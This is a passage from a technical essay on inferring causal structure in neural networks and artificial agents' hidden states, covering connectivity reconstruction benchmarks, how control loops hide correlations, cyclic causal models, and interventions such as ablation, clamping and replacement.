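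Wakhloo and Mizera speculate that their method would still work if the shared patterns changed slowly enough. That is plausible for the brain, since slow patterns contribute little to fast correlations. But an agent that updates in discrete steps has a maximum frequency of one cycle every two steps, so a researcher can't keep raising the frequency until the effects of indirect paths disappear.

Suppose each unit retains half its last value and affects the next unit with a weight of 0.5. At the highest frequency, a single link multiplies a fluctuation by 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.33. Two links multiply it by 0.11, so the indirect path is still a third as strong as the direct one. In a layer of 100 units, up to 98 such paths may connect any two units, though most will be weaker.

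Discrete steps do help identify direct links. A path of two links takes at least two steps, so an influence that arrives after one step must have come through a direct link. The lagged regression uses this, but it requires a record of every relevant component, whereas the high-frequency method requires records of only the two neurons in question.

### The same wiring in different regimes

How much of a network's wiring a method recovers can depend on how active and how noisy the network is. In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated cultures of 512 neurons, divided into 64 modules of eight on a square grid. They varied the strength of excitation, the noise level and the average length of the axons, the fibers that carry signals to other neurons. Cultures with short axons had few connections between modules.

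Barjuan and colleagues estimated the links from 200 seconds of activity using a version of transfer entropy designed for spikes. They kept the links whose scores were at least one, two or three standard deviations above the mean. For the loosest and strictest cutoffs, the table shows the best true positive rate and the best precision across all levels of excitation and noise, which may come from different conditions.

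| Average axon length | True positive rate, loose cutoff | Precision, loose cutoff | True positive rate, strict cutoff | Precision, strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 mm | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Even in the best case, only about half of the reported links were real. The estimates were still far better than chance. In the cultures with the shortest axons, about 1% of pairs were linked, so a reported pair was up to 40 times as likely to be linked as a random pair. The estimates can therefore help in deciding which links to test first, but they are weak evidence for any particular link.

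The method best balanced finding links against avoiding false ones at intermediate levels of excitation and noise. The neurons fired almost at random when excitation was weak and noise was high, and fired together in bursts when excitation was strong and noise was low. Barjuan and colleagues cite earlier simulations which found that such bursts make direct influences hard to tell from indirect ones. The method usually recovered links best where the share of active neurons varied most widely over time, although this relation was weak in the cultures with the shortest axons.

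The shape of the inferred network also changed while the wiring stayed the same. At intermediate axon lengths, strong excitation and low noise made the network look more modular than it was, while weak excitation and high noise made it look less modular. A test on a maze agent that is still exploring may therefore be weak evidence of the method's accuracy once the agent settles into a repeating route.

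### Accurate predictions from the wrong wiring

Researchers who can't check the connections of a fitted model often judge it by how well it predicts activity. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* shows how misleading this can be, using a simulated zebrafish that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. The study used 36 of the fish's neural units, with three patterns of visual motion for fitting the models and a fourth for a final test.

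In an automated search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of candidate models for predicting activity. The search found a model whose error on the three familiar patterns, averaged over all prediction lengths, was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. Its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern.

The model's connections were also wrong. In the fish's true circuit, a brain area called the late pretectum takes its input from the early pretectum and has no recurrent connections. The model lacked most of this input and had recurrent connections within the late pretectum, so it relied on memory instead of the sensory input the fish uses.

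A second search used a list of which connections exist and which do not, without their strengths or signs. Its best model had less than a thirtieth of the previous error in its sensitivities and less than a fifth of the previous error in its response to a large push. It also did much better on the fourth pattern. Some of the improvement came from the list itself, which ruled out the false recurrent connections. But the model also had the correct signs and relative sizes for the real connections, which the search had to find.

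When its visual input was set to zero, the true circuit predicted activity less accurately than a crude forecast that activity would stay at its recent average. Without the input, the circuit's activity decayed to rest. Choosing between models by predictive accuracy alone would have rejected the correct mechanism because an input was missing.

Delavari, Oruc and Murphy (2024), in *SynapsNet*, found a similar gap. They simulated 600 neurons with known connections and gave each method the activity of 200 of them. CURBD, which fits a recurrent network to the recordings, explained 93% of the variance in the activity but failed to recover the connections. Correlations at a lag of one step recovered them with an average accuracy of 30% over 50 simulations. The paper's method, SynapsNet, exceeded 80%, although its predictions of new activity correlated with the actual activity at only 0.36.

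Delavari and colleagues suspect that CURBD overfitted the data. The two prediction scores are not directly comparable, because CURBD was scored on activity it was trained to reproduce. The test also favored SynapsNet, which assumes that each neuron receives a weighted sum of the others' activity along with signals about behaviour. The simulation generated its data in much the same way, so the test involved little of the mismatch that Das and Fiete warn about.

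*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) tested fitted models on simulated systems with known dynamics. The accuracy of a model's predictions when it ran on its own was a better guide to whether it had recovered the hidden state than how well it reproduced the recorded activity. Recovery also improved with more interventions, especially when they varied in size and came at irregular times.

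*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron whose equations are known. It warns that recovering the neuron's hidden states does not prove that a model has recovered the mechanism.

### False attractors from partial recordings

A model fitted to partial recordings of a circuit can get the circuit's memory mechanism wrong. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, compared two simulated networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, in which feedback can sustain a pattern of activity at any level. The other was a feedforward chain, which retains an input only by passing it from one stage to the next.

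Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each recording. Both models reproduced the activity very well, and both indicated a line attractor. A common score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a fitted model's two longest time constants, and a value above 1 counts as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, though the chain had no long time constant.

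A simpler chain shows where the false memory comes from. Each unit retains half of its last value, takes half of the last value of the unit before it, and has independent noise of variance 1. All the eigenvalues are 0.5, so no pattern sustains itself. Suppose the researcher records only the final unit and regresses each of its values on the one before:

| Units in the chain | Fitted share retained per step | True share retained by the final unit |
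|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The input from a long chain changes slowly because each stage smooths it. The fitted model includes no other units, so it represents this slowness as the final unit's own memory. For a chain of 100, it predicts that more than half of a push to the final unit will remain after ten steps, when only a thousandth actually will. A single intervention would expose this error, and Qian and colleagues likewise recommend direct perturbations for testing supposed attractors.

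They also prove that if the connections are symmetric, as in a classic line attractor, partial recording cannot make the longest time constant look longer than it is. In that case, the fitted model correctly identifies a good line attractor even from a small sample. This error arises in networks like the chain, where signals pass mainly in one direction and can grow temporarily before they fade. In nonlinear networks, partial recording can also produce false fixed points and false repeating cycles.

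Recording more of the network does not steadily reduce the bias. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly fitted models showed this one-way, temporary growth. The models underestimated it when they included less than half of the network and overestimated it when they included more. They matched the true value only when they included the whole network.

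A researcher with an agent's complete activation record can still make the same error by analyzing only a few principal components or one probe direction, or by leaving out the environment's state. The fitted model could then show a self-sustaining loop that the agent doesn't contain.

Some newer methods explicitly include unrecorded neurons. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) adds nodes to represent them, and its method recovered the connections of simulated ring networks more accurately than standard methods did. A test on a particular agent would be needed to show whether the method is accurate enough for that agent.

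### Planting connections in a copy of the agent

The most relevant test network is usually a copy of the agent, because it has the right inputs, time scales and environment. The researcher changes a few of its connections and checks whether the analysis detects the changes. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* includes a test of this kind on simulated neurons. Under ideal conditions, its method misclassified fewer than 1% of the connections in a random network of 1,000 neurons. It also found a chain of neurons hidden inside a random network.

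In a simple recurrent network, the researcher plants a link from unit A to unit B by adding w to the weight from A to B. If A and B are instead perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, the researcher adds w v uᵀ to the weight matrix. In a network with gates, A may also affect B through the gates, so removing a link requires removing those routes too.

The planted changes should include cases in which the right answer is that there is no influence:

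| Change to the copy | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Add a link from A to B, at several strengths | An added influence from A to B with the planted sign and size |
| Remove every direct route from A to B | No direct effect of A on B |
| Remove the direct routes between A and B and let C feed both | A correlation, but no direct effect in either direction |
| Add links of opposite sign between A and B | Influence in both directions, with opposite signs |

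The researcher then recomputes the Jacobian to get the new direct effects. Measuring total effects requires perturbing the changed copy while it runs in its environment, because the new link may also alter the agent's actions. The researcher should check that the copy still performs the task and that its variances, time scales and largest eigenvalues are similar to the original's. A planted loop can make a stable network unstable, and the method would then be tested in a different regime from the original's.

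The test should cover the whole analysis, including the centering, the choice of components, the baseline and the cutoff. Ideally, a colleague plants the links and keeps the list hidden until the analysis is finished. For example, a copy of the circuit with no link from A to B would expose the false coefficient a regression gives when it omits persistent observations.

Repeating the test with links of several strengths shows how strong a link must be for the analysis to find it reliably. Tests without a link show how often the analysis reports one falsely. If it reports no links in 60 independent tests of this kind, the researcher can be 95% confident that the false-report rate is below about 5%. A 5% rate may be good enough for one claim chosen in advance, but in a search through all 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 units, it would produce nearly 500 false links.

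When researchers can't alter the agent, or the claim concerns a path through an environment that is hard to change, they can test the analysis on a surrogate, a simulated system that reproduces the agent's main statistics but lacks the suspected link. If the analysis still detects the link, the original finding could be an artifact. Evolved agents with known wiring, such as Seth's, can serve as further test cases.

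A surrogate should include the nonlinearities, shared inputs and missing variables that the researcher expects in the agent, even when they violate the assumptions of the analysis. A linear regression will do well on data from a linear network with independent noise, but this is little evidence of its accuracy on a saturating network with persistent observations.

If the analysis misses planted links as strong as the claimed one, its failure to find that link in the agent is not evidence that the link is absent. Finding a link in the agent is little evidence that it exists if the analysis often reports links that the researcher has removed.

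## Why a control loop can remove the correlations one looks for

A control loop keeps its controlled variable nearly constant, so the variable's correlations with its own causes and effects can be close to zero even when the sensitivities are large. An analysis can therefore miss very strong links in a control loop, even if it detects much weaker ones in tests with planted links.

### Why faithfulness usually seems safe

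Most methods for inferring causes from recordings assume faithfulness, which Kennaway sums up as "no causation without correlation". More exactly, they assume that two variables are uncorrelated, overall or after conditioning on others, only where the pattern of causal links requires it.

The assumption fails if effects cancel. Suppose A affects B directly with weight a and also indirectly through C, with weight b from A to C and weight c from C to B. In a linear system with independent noise, the covariance of A and B is A's variance times a + bc, which is zero only if a = −bc. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous range, this has probability zero. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) gives the standard argument for linear systems with Gaussian noise: exact cancellation requires the parameters to solve a polynomial equation, and the solutions take up no volume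 in parameter space.

Near-cancellations are much more common than exact ones. If a, b and c are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, a + bc is within 0.1 of zero about 10% of the time. A short record may not reveal an effect that small, though a long enough one would. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that the set of near-violations can be surprisingly large.

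These arguments treat the weights as random, but training selects them for performance. If an agent earns more reward by holding a variable steady, training favors weights that cancel disturbances to it. *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters* (2022) similarly argues that the mechanisms that maintain equilibrium in complex evolved systems are very likely to violate faithfulness.

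### Kennaway's controller

Kennaway's first example has two equations:

dO/dt = 100 (R − P)

P = O + D

P is the controlled variable, R is the reference, O is the controller's output and D is the disturbance. O rises while P is below R and falls while P is above R. R stays at 0, and D varies smoothly and randomly over about a second.

If D jumps from 0 to 1, P also jumps to 1, and O begins to fall at a rate of 100 per second. This lowers P, which slows the fall. After 0.01 seconds P is down to 0.37, and after 0.05 seconds it is 0.007 and O is −0.993. The controller changes O until P is back at zero, which leaves O at −D even though the controller never measures D.

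Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds. The table compares his correlations with the direct effects in the equations.

| Pair | Correlation | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | 0.002 | Raising P by 1 lowers O by 0.1 per step; raising O by 1 raises P by 1 |
| P and D | 0.043 | Raising D by 1 raises P by 1 |
| O and D | −0.999 | None |

Unrelated signals that vary this slowly often correlate by chance, so Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, both directly linked pairs are uncorrelated. The only strong correlation is between O and D, which affect each other only through P.

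A short calculation explains all three numbers. Because R is zero, P is −0.01 times the rate of change of O. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because it rises through each value about as often as it falls, so O and P are uncorrelated. Since D = P − O, the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P, and their correlation is P's standard deviation divided by D's. Kennaway found that D's standard deviation was 23.2 times P's, which gives a correlation of 1/23.2, or 0.043. The correlation between O and D is then −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999.

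Changing the gain from 100 does not restore the correlation between O and P, because the calculated correlation is zero for any positive gain. A higher gain also makes P vary less, which further lowers its correlation with D. More data only makes the estimates of these small correlations more precise. This is why Kennaway calls the violation robust. In the earlier two-unit loop, by contrast, the correlation was zero only because the two units had equal noise.

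Feedback removes the need for exact tuning. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a homeowner who measures the outdoor temperature each morning and sets the heating or cooling to offset it. The correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature disappears only if the offset is exact, and offsetting each degree by 0.999 degrees would leave a small correlation. Kennaway's controller needs no such calibration because it responds to whatever deviation remains in P. Biologists call a similar property robust perfect adaptation, in which a variable returns to its old value despite a lasting disturbance, without finely tuned parameters. Hirono, Gupta and Khammash (2023), in *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, trace it to feedback that integrates the error, as O does here.

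### Varying references and unmeasured disturbances

In Kennaway's second example, the reference R varies in the same way as the disturbance D, but independently of it. P now follows R with a correlation of 0.998. This requires O to be close to R − D, so O correlates at 0.72 with R and −0.72 with D.

O depends directly only on the error, R − P, but its correlation with the error is −0.002. The error also has no significant correlation with R, P or D. A researcher looking for the error signal in an agent could therefore find a component that correlates with nothing else in the loop, even though it drives the output.

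The result depends partly on where the integration happens. Kennaway also simulated a controller whose output is a multiple of the error, in an environment that integrates the output. The output then correlates perfectly with the error, but still hardly at all with P or R, the two variables from which the controller calculates the error.

Knowing that P = O + D is not enough to recover the relation if part of the disturbance is unmeasured. In a version with a constant reference, Kennaway assumed that a researcher could measure a part of D that accounted for 90% of its variance. The sum of O and this measured part correlated with P at only 0.13, because the unmeasured part varied about seven times as much as P.

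### What this looks like in an agent's record

Suppose P and O are components of an agent's hidden state, and D affects P through the observations. In the first example, P accounts for about 0.2% of the combined variance of P and O. A researcher who keeps only the principal components that explain 99% of the variance would discard P, even though it is the variable the loop controls.

O, however, would look like a sensor for the disturbance. A probe could read D from O almost perfectly, even though O receives no direct input from D. Kennaway gives the example of a candle burning near a room thermostat. The furnace runs less while the candle burns, and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a device that detects candles, although the thermostat senses only its own temperature.

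Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, reach a related conclusion about engineered systems. When a controller integrates the error, the measured value of the controlled variable carries no information about constant disturbances once the system has settled. They advise inferring the disturbances from the controller's output instead.

A strong correlation between P and D may only mean that control is poor. In the first example, the correlation equals P's standard deviation divided by D's. It is 0.5 for a controller that only halves the variation and 0.01 for one that reduces it a hundredfold, though D's direct effect on P is the same in both. As an agent gets better at control during training, the correlation falls, and a researcher could mistake this for a weakening of D's direct effect on P.

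### The test for a controlled variable

Kennaway recommends finding controlled variables with a test from William Powers, who studied behaviour as a form of control. The researcher disturbs a variable and checks whether it moves much less than expected. If it does, something must be opposing the disturbance, and the next step is to find out what.

This requires a prediction of how the variable would move without the loop. For models of biological feedback, Gómez-Schiavon and El-Samad (2022), in *CoRa*, get one by comparing the system with a copy in which a constant replaces the feedback signal. The constant equals the signal's value before the disturbance, so both versions start in the same state. They then apply the same small disturbance to both and divide the change in the variable's logarithm with feedback by the change without it. A ratio of 0 means the feedback removes the whole effect,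 and 1 means it makes no difference.

A simulated agent is easy to copy in this way. (If the variable can be zero or negative, the researcher can use ordinary differences instead of logarithms.) In Kennaway's first example, the test would go as follows:

1. Raise D by 1 and keep it there.
2. Do the same in a copy with O held constant. P rises to 1 and stays there.
3. Compare the responses. With the loop intact, P is only 0.007 above its reference after 0.05 seconds, so the ratio is 0.007.
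4. Look for what opposes the push. O has fallen by 0.993, and lowering O lowers P.
5. Cut the path from P to O in the original system and push again. P now stays at 1, which confirms that this path was responsible.

In an agent, the researcher usually doesn't know at step 2 which path to cut. They can make a first prediction by applying the update rule while holding the rest of the hidden state to the values it took in an undisturbed run. At step 4, the candidates are components and actions that change in response to the push and move the variable in the opposite direction. Several may counteract the push together, in which case cutting just one would restore only part of the disturbance's effect.

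The push should add a disturbance to the variable rather than fix it at a new value. Fixing the variable breaks the loop, because the controller can no longer change it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that fixing one variable in a two-way loop has the same effect on the other as it would if the link ran only one way. Such an intervention can therefore measure one link of the loop, but not how the loop corrects the variable.

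Disturbances also have to be small and slow enough for the controller to handle. Gómez-Schiavon and El-Samad found that in one model, the ratio jumped from almost 0 to 1 once a molecule in the feedback path saturated. A researcher who tested only large disturbances would have concluded that there was no control.

The researcher doesn't need to know the reference in advance to detect control. *Nature of Control*, an online demonstration in which a person steers a cursor against a disturbance, includes a stability measure for this purpose. If the person keeps the cursor an inch to the right of the target, the distance from the target is large, but the stability measure still shows good control. Similarly, an agent may hold a component steady at a value that means nothing to the researcher.

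The agent may also control something slightly different from what the researcher measures. For example, an agent that seems to hold its position steady might be controlling a mixture of position and velocity. Repeating the test on several related quantities can help, because the one with the lowest ratio is the best candidate for the controlled quantity.

### Decay, saturation and redundancy

A disturbed variable can return or stay still without any regulation. Suppose a component keeps half of its value from one step to the next and has no other input. After a single push of 1, its value shrinks to 0.03 in five steps, and cutting any other path doesn't change this. If the push of 1 is repeated at every step, the value settles at 2. Some controllers also leave a small error, so an error that remains doesn't rule out regulation, and the test therefore includes cutting the suspected control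 path.

Saturation can also make a unit's output look controlled. A unit that computes tanh of its input changes by only 0.004 when the input rises from 3 to 4. Gómez-Schiavon and El-Samad warn that people can mistake such a flat response for nearly perfect control. Their ratio avoids this mistake because the copy without feedback saturates in the same way. Perturbing the unit's output directly also helps, because saturation of the input does not correct a change in the output.

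When components are redundant, changing one of them changes only part of what determines the agent's action. If the action depends on the average of ten components that carry the same value, raising one of them by 1 raises the average by only 0.1. The action may hardly change, even though no other component has moved to oppose the change. Raising all ten by 1 raises the average by 1, whereas a control loop holding the average steady would oppose this change too.

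A component that helps oppose a disturbance may not determine where the variable settles. *Driver versus navigator causation in biology*, which discusses insulin and blood sugar after fasting, argues that parts of a feedback loop can have a demonstrable effect after a disturbance but none on the steady level. In an agent, cutting a path might slow the variable's return without changing where it settles. The researcher should therefore follow the variable until it settles, and say whether the claim is about the speed of the return or the final level.

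### Saving every step, adding noise and watching transients

Recording an agent at finer time intervals solves part of the problem. In Kennaway's simulation, each new value of O is the last value minus 0.1 times P. Regressing O on the previous values of O and P therefore gives weights of exactly 1 and −0.1, even though O and P are uncorrelated at any given time step. A researcher who saves every hidden state can recover this link without intervention.

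The link in the other direction, from O to P, can't be detected unless the record includes D. Raising O by 1 raises P by 1, but regressing P on O gives a weight of zero because D has nearly always moved the opposite way to O. Adding the previous values of O and P to the regression does not fix this, because together they determine the present O exactly, so the regression cannot separate its effect from theirs. This seriously limits claims about the environmental path, where the researcher often can't record every disturbance.

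Sampling less often makes the dependence between variables even harder to detect. Kennaway illustrates this with a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Voltage and current are uncorrelated, even though there is only one causal link and nothing cancels it. On short time scales, a plot of one against the other still shows organized paths. But if the voltage varies at random and the samples are further apart than the time over which it stays correlated with itself, even nonlinear measures of dependence are almost zero.

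The instrumental-variable method described earlier can recover the effect of O on P. If the researcher adds small random numbers to O at every step and uses them as the instrument, the estimate is 1, which is correct. This works because the random numbers are unrelated to D.

Desai and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary regression gets the sign wrong. In their loop, x₁ raises x₂, x₂ lowers x₁, and both receive noise. Holding x₁ one unit higher would raise x₂ by 1, but regressing x₂ on x₁ gives −0.125. After they added a random signal to x₁, the ordinary regression gave only 0.035, but using the signal as an instrumental variable gave 0.990. Added noise therefore helps most when the researcher knows its values and uses them in the analysis.

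In the homeowner example, if the homeowner makes random errors when setting the heating, an ordinary regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and the heating setting gives the correct, opposite effects. This works because the record includes the outdoor temperature, which is the disturbance.

Researchers can also look at transients, the brief changes before a loop settles. After D jumps, P is visibly displaced for a few hundredths of a second while O responds. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that control violates faithfulness differently from canceling paths, and that the usual defenses of the faithfulness assumption do not apply to control. But he argues that causal inference is still possible, because models at different time scales can represent the causes correctly.

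Kennaway is more pessimistic about transients in ordinary recordings. He simulated disturbances that changed ten times faster than the controller could respond, and the output still had no correlation with the controlled variable. When several controllers work at different speeds, he expects fast disturbances to produce only confusing patterns. He made the same general argument again in 2020. He objects to inferring causes from recordings alone but accepts that experiments can reveal them. For an agent, causing a transient of known size at a known time is therefore safer than searching the record for one.

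### Perfect adaptation

Some methods for inferring causes explicitly allow feedback. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies systems in which a variable responds to a lasting change but then returns to its old value. Its simplest example is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Widening the drain makes the water flow out faster at first, which lowers the water level and therefore the pressure at the drain, until the outflow again equals the inflow. Once the tub has settled, the size of the drain affects the level and the pressure but not the outflow.

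Blom and Mooij use separate graphs for temporary effects, lasting effects and the independences in data recorded after the system settles. In the bathtub, the level determines the pressure and the pressure drives the outflow. In the graph of independences, the arrows run the other way, from outflow to pressure to level. An algorithm that infers causes from these independences could get the arrows backward even with unlimited data.

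They also prove that a test using only data from the settled system can detect perfect adaptation. The researcher changes the equation that directly governs a variable and lets the system settle again. If the variable's distribution is the same as before, the system is capable of perfect adaptation. In an agent, this could mean changing the weights into one component and checking whether its settled values stay the same.

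The test requires that the researcher know which equation has changed, that the system have a single settled state both before and after the change, and that the change be large enough to alter everything it can affect in the long run. A second form of the test looks for changes in variables that, according to the graph of independences, should not respond. If the researcher learns that graph from data, this form again assumes faithfulness, though to a different graph.

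The bathtub adapts perfectly, but it is not a control system in Kennaway's sense because it uses no energy source to correct the outflow. The outflow would still pass the test for a controlled variable, since the falling water level opposes the change in outflow, and holding the level fixed would prevent the outflow from returning to its original value. Nothing in a hidden state clearly corresponds to an energy source. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that an internal loop regulates a component, but not that the loop contains a separate reference or error signal.

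### What cyclic causal models need

A cyclic causal model has one equation for each variable and allows the equations to form loops. The variables take the values that satisfy all the equations at once. Desai and colleagues explain that replacing a loop with its settled response requires the loop's equations to have exactly one solution for each set of inputs. The self-exciting unit that stores one bit fails this requirement because it can settle at either of two values for the same input.

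A system with only one equilibrium may never reach it. In one of their examples, a loop without damping oscillates between 0 and 1 forever, though its only equilibrium is 0.5. Its average over time matches the equilibrium, but most of its individual states do not. A maze agent whose hidden state keeps cycling through the same values could give equally misleading averages.

Methods for learning a cyclic model from data need further assumptions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a 1996 method by Thomas Richardson that assumes a form of faithfulness. A 2018 method by Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij also allows hidden common causes and nonlinear relations, but according to Blom and Mooij, it needs a version of faithfulness suited to graphs with cycles. Independences alone also cannot distinguish some feedback structures from each other.

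Other methods use the shape of the noise distribution. *Causal Discovery for Linear Non-Gaussian Models with Disjoint Cycles* (Drton, Garrote-López and colleagues, 2025) assumes linear equations, non-Gaussian noise and cycles that share no variables. A typical recurrent layer violates the last condition because each unit belongs to many cycles.

*The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (Oh, Han and Park, 2026) allows overlapping cycles and does not assume that causally linked variables correlate. It requires linear equations, independent noise that is Gaussian in at most one variable, and an invertibility condition that rules out certain degenerate feedback. The method finds which variables belong to the same group of connected loops and which groups affect one another, but not the causal links inside a group. If nearly all of an agent's units are on cycles with one another,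 the method would put those units in one group.

Good control also makes the method's task harder. Oh and colleagues' guarantee about how much data the method needs assumes that no weighted sum of the variables has a variance close to zero. In Kennaway's first example, O and D each have a variance of about 1, but their sum, P, has a variance of only about 0.002, which better control would reduce further.

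Benchmarks may not reveal these problems. *TCD-Arena* (2026), which tests methods for inferring causes from time series, creates violations of faithfulness by adjusting one path to cancel another. A method that does well on this test could still fail on an agent with a control loop. A more relevant test would plant an integrating controller with a known controlled variable in a copy of the agent and check whether the method finds the links in both directions.

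## Intervening on the hidden state to test the claim

Recordings can miss the strongest links in a control loop, but changing one component usually reveals them within a few steps. This is easy in a simulated agent, where the researcher can start two runs from the same saved state with the same random numbers, change a component in only one, and compare them. Interpreting the effect of the change is harder, because different changes test different claims, and some put the network into states it would never reach by itself.

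### Five interventions on one loop

A small internal control loop shows how the results of different interventions compare:

h₁(t+1) = 0.5 h₁(t) − 0.5 h₂(t) + d(t)

h₂(t+1) = h₂(t) + 0.2 h₁(t)

Here h₁ is the controlled variable, its reference is zero, and d is the disturbance. h₂ accumulates the past values of h₁ and pushes h₁ in the opposite direction. If d changes from 0 to 1 and stays there, h₁ rises to 1.65 within three steps and then returns to zero. h₂ settles at 2, where its effect on h₁ cancels d.

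| Intervention | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small push | Add 0.1 to h₁ at one step, then let everything respond | h₂ is 0.02 higher one step later |
| Ablation | Hold h₂ at its average from undisturbed runs, then set d to 1 | h₁ rises to 2 and stays there |
| Clamping | Hold h₁ at 1 at every step | h₂ rises by 0.2 per step without limit |
| Replacement | Set h₂ once to its value from another run, in which d was 1 and the loop had settled | h₁ is 1 lower at the next step, although this run has no disturbance |
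| Cutting a connection | Set the weight from h₁ to h₂ to zero, then set d to 1 | h₁ rises to 2 and stays there |

A small push to the hidden state tests for a direct effect if the researcher compares the runs with and without the push after one step, and for a total effect if the researcher follows both runs until they no longer differ. A small push keeps the network close to states it normally visits, but it may not show much about the effects of large disturbances.

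Ablation removes a component's variation, so it tests whether the rest of the agent depends on that variation. It removes the component's influence on everything at once, while cutting a connection removes only the influence that passes through that connection. The two give the same result here only because h₁ and h₂ are the whole network. Setting a weight to zero also removes the average input the receiver got through it. To avoid this, the researcher can leave the weight unchanged and feed the receiver the sender's values from the undisturbed run.

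A clamp tests the effect of a lasting change. In the example, it also shows that h₂ accumulates, since h₂ keeps rising for as long as the clamp holds h₁ away from zero, though in a real network h₂ would eventually saturate. But the clamp breaks the loop, as fixing any controlled variable does.

Replacement tests what information a component carries. A value of 2 in h₂ is the correction for a disturbance of 1, and moving it into an undisturbed run lowers h₁ by that amount. The researcher can predict the direction and size of this change, so replacement is a more demanding test than ablation, where the researcher can often predict only that something will get worse.

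### Starting point, size and timing

Two runs from the same start remain comparable only if they use the same random numbers at the same steps. If a push makes the agent reach the goal early, for example, and the environment draws an extra random number to begin a new episode, every later draw will be matched to the wrong draw in the other run. Giving each step its own seed avoids this. The effect may also differ between starting states, so the researcher should repeat the test from many saved states, ideally in separate mazes.

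The size of a push involves a trade-off. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, bounds the error in an estimated effect, per unit of push, by

cε + τ/ε + ν

where ε is the size of the push. The constant c grows with the curvature of the network's response, τ is any noise that does not cancel between the two runs, and ν is the remaining sampling error. Large pushes suffer from curvature, and tiny ones magnify the noise. The best size for measuring a local effect is √(τ/c), which is very small when paired runs remove nearly all the noise. Pushes that test a control loop should instead match the disturbances in the claim, which are usually larger.

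Gradients can still help predict the effects of large interventions if the researcher checks them against some real ones. In a small transformer, Erramilli found that gradients explained 94% of the variation in the effects of moderate interventions but 82% for larger ones. Multiplying all the predictions by a single fitted factor raised the 82% to 96%, and fitting that factor on eight real interventions was enough to reach about 95%. A single factor can't help if the gradient misses an effect altogether, as with a closed gate.

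Timing matters because an agent may depend on a component at some steps and not at others. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a procedure that also works for agents. They studied language models that reason through six successive hidden states instead of in words. They overwrote the state at one step, kept the randomness the same, let the model recompute the later states, and measured how far its predictions of the correct answer shifted at each later step. Repeating this for every step shows which steps influence which, and many of the strongest influences skipped the steps in between. When they set one state at a time to zero, the share of final answers that changed depended on the step, and in several models it was highest for the middle steps.

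The researcher also has to follow the whole hidden state after a push, because the effect can move into other directions, as it did in Chen and Liu's world model. The test has to run long enough to allow for different recovery times. In the navigation study by Li and colleagues, maze agents soon returned to their usual cycle, but agents in two video games with moving opponents or prey took much longer, and in some runs recovered only partially. With a short test of the game agents, the researchers could have mistaken a slow recovery for a permanent effect.

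### Matched controls and side effects

A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb an agent, so the researcher needs to repeat each intervention with random directions, changing the state by the same amount. A direction drawn at random from all 100 dimensions is a poor control because the agent's states may hardly vary along most of it. A fairer control uses random directions within the range of states the agent visits, chosen to account for a similar share of the variance as the tested directions. If the original test changes ten directions, the control should also change ten.

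Even a well-controlled success does not show that the intervention worked as intended. Erramilli trained a transformer on text-like sequences produced by two independent hidden processes, for which the ideal belief about each process is known exactly. A controller then steered the model's belief about one process toward a target. Steering in the correct direction reduced the mean squared error from 25.02 without control to 3.56. When Erramilli deliberately mixed the second process into both the estimate and the direction of the push, the error was still only 4.81, but the belief about the second process moved about twice as much, 0.079 instead of 0.037.

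Someone who looked only at the target would have concluded the mixed direction was nearly right. (The test changed the estimate and the push together, so it cannot show which caused the side effect.) A researcher who pushes a supposed velocity component in the sliding-mass agent should therefore also check quantities that should stay the same if the claim is true, such as the agent's estimate of position.

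### Separating the internal and environmental paths

A researcher can separate the internal path from the environmental path by comparing each of three runs with an undisturbed run from the same start. In the first, the researcher pushes the component and lets the agent run freely, which gives the full effect. The second repeats the push but replays the observations from the undisturbed run, so that only the internal path can act. The third omits the push and replays the observations from the first run, which gives the effect of the environmental path alone.

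In the earlier example where the environment opposed the agent's hidden state, the full effect two steps after a push of 1 was 0.21, and the two separate effects were 0.81 and −0.6. The separate effects add up to the full one in any linear network. In a nonlinear network they may not, and the difference is how much one path changes the response to the other.

Replay can also create stable behaviour that the running agent would not have. Li and colleagues found repeating cycles by replaying observations, but most were "ghost orbits", whose actions would not have produced the observations that sustained them. In a real maze, the agent would soon see something different and leave the cycle. A loop that appears under replay therefore needs to be checked in the freely running agent, unless the claim is only about the internal path.

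### Transplanting a memory between maze agents

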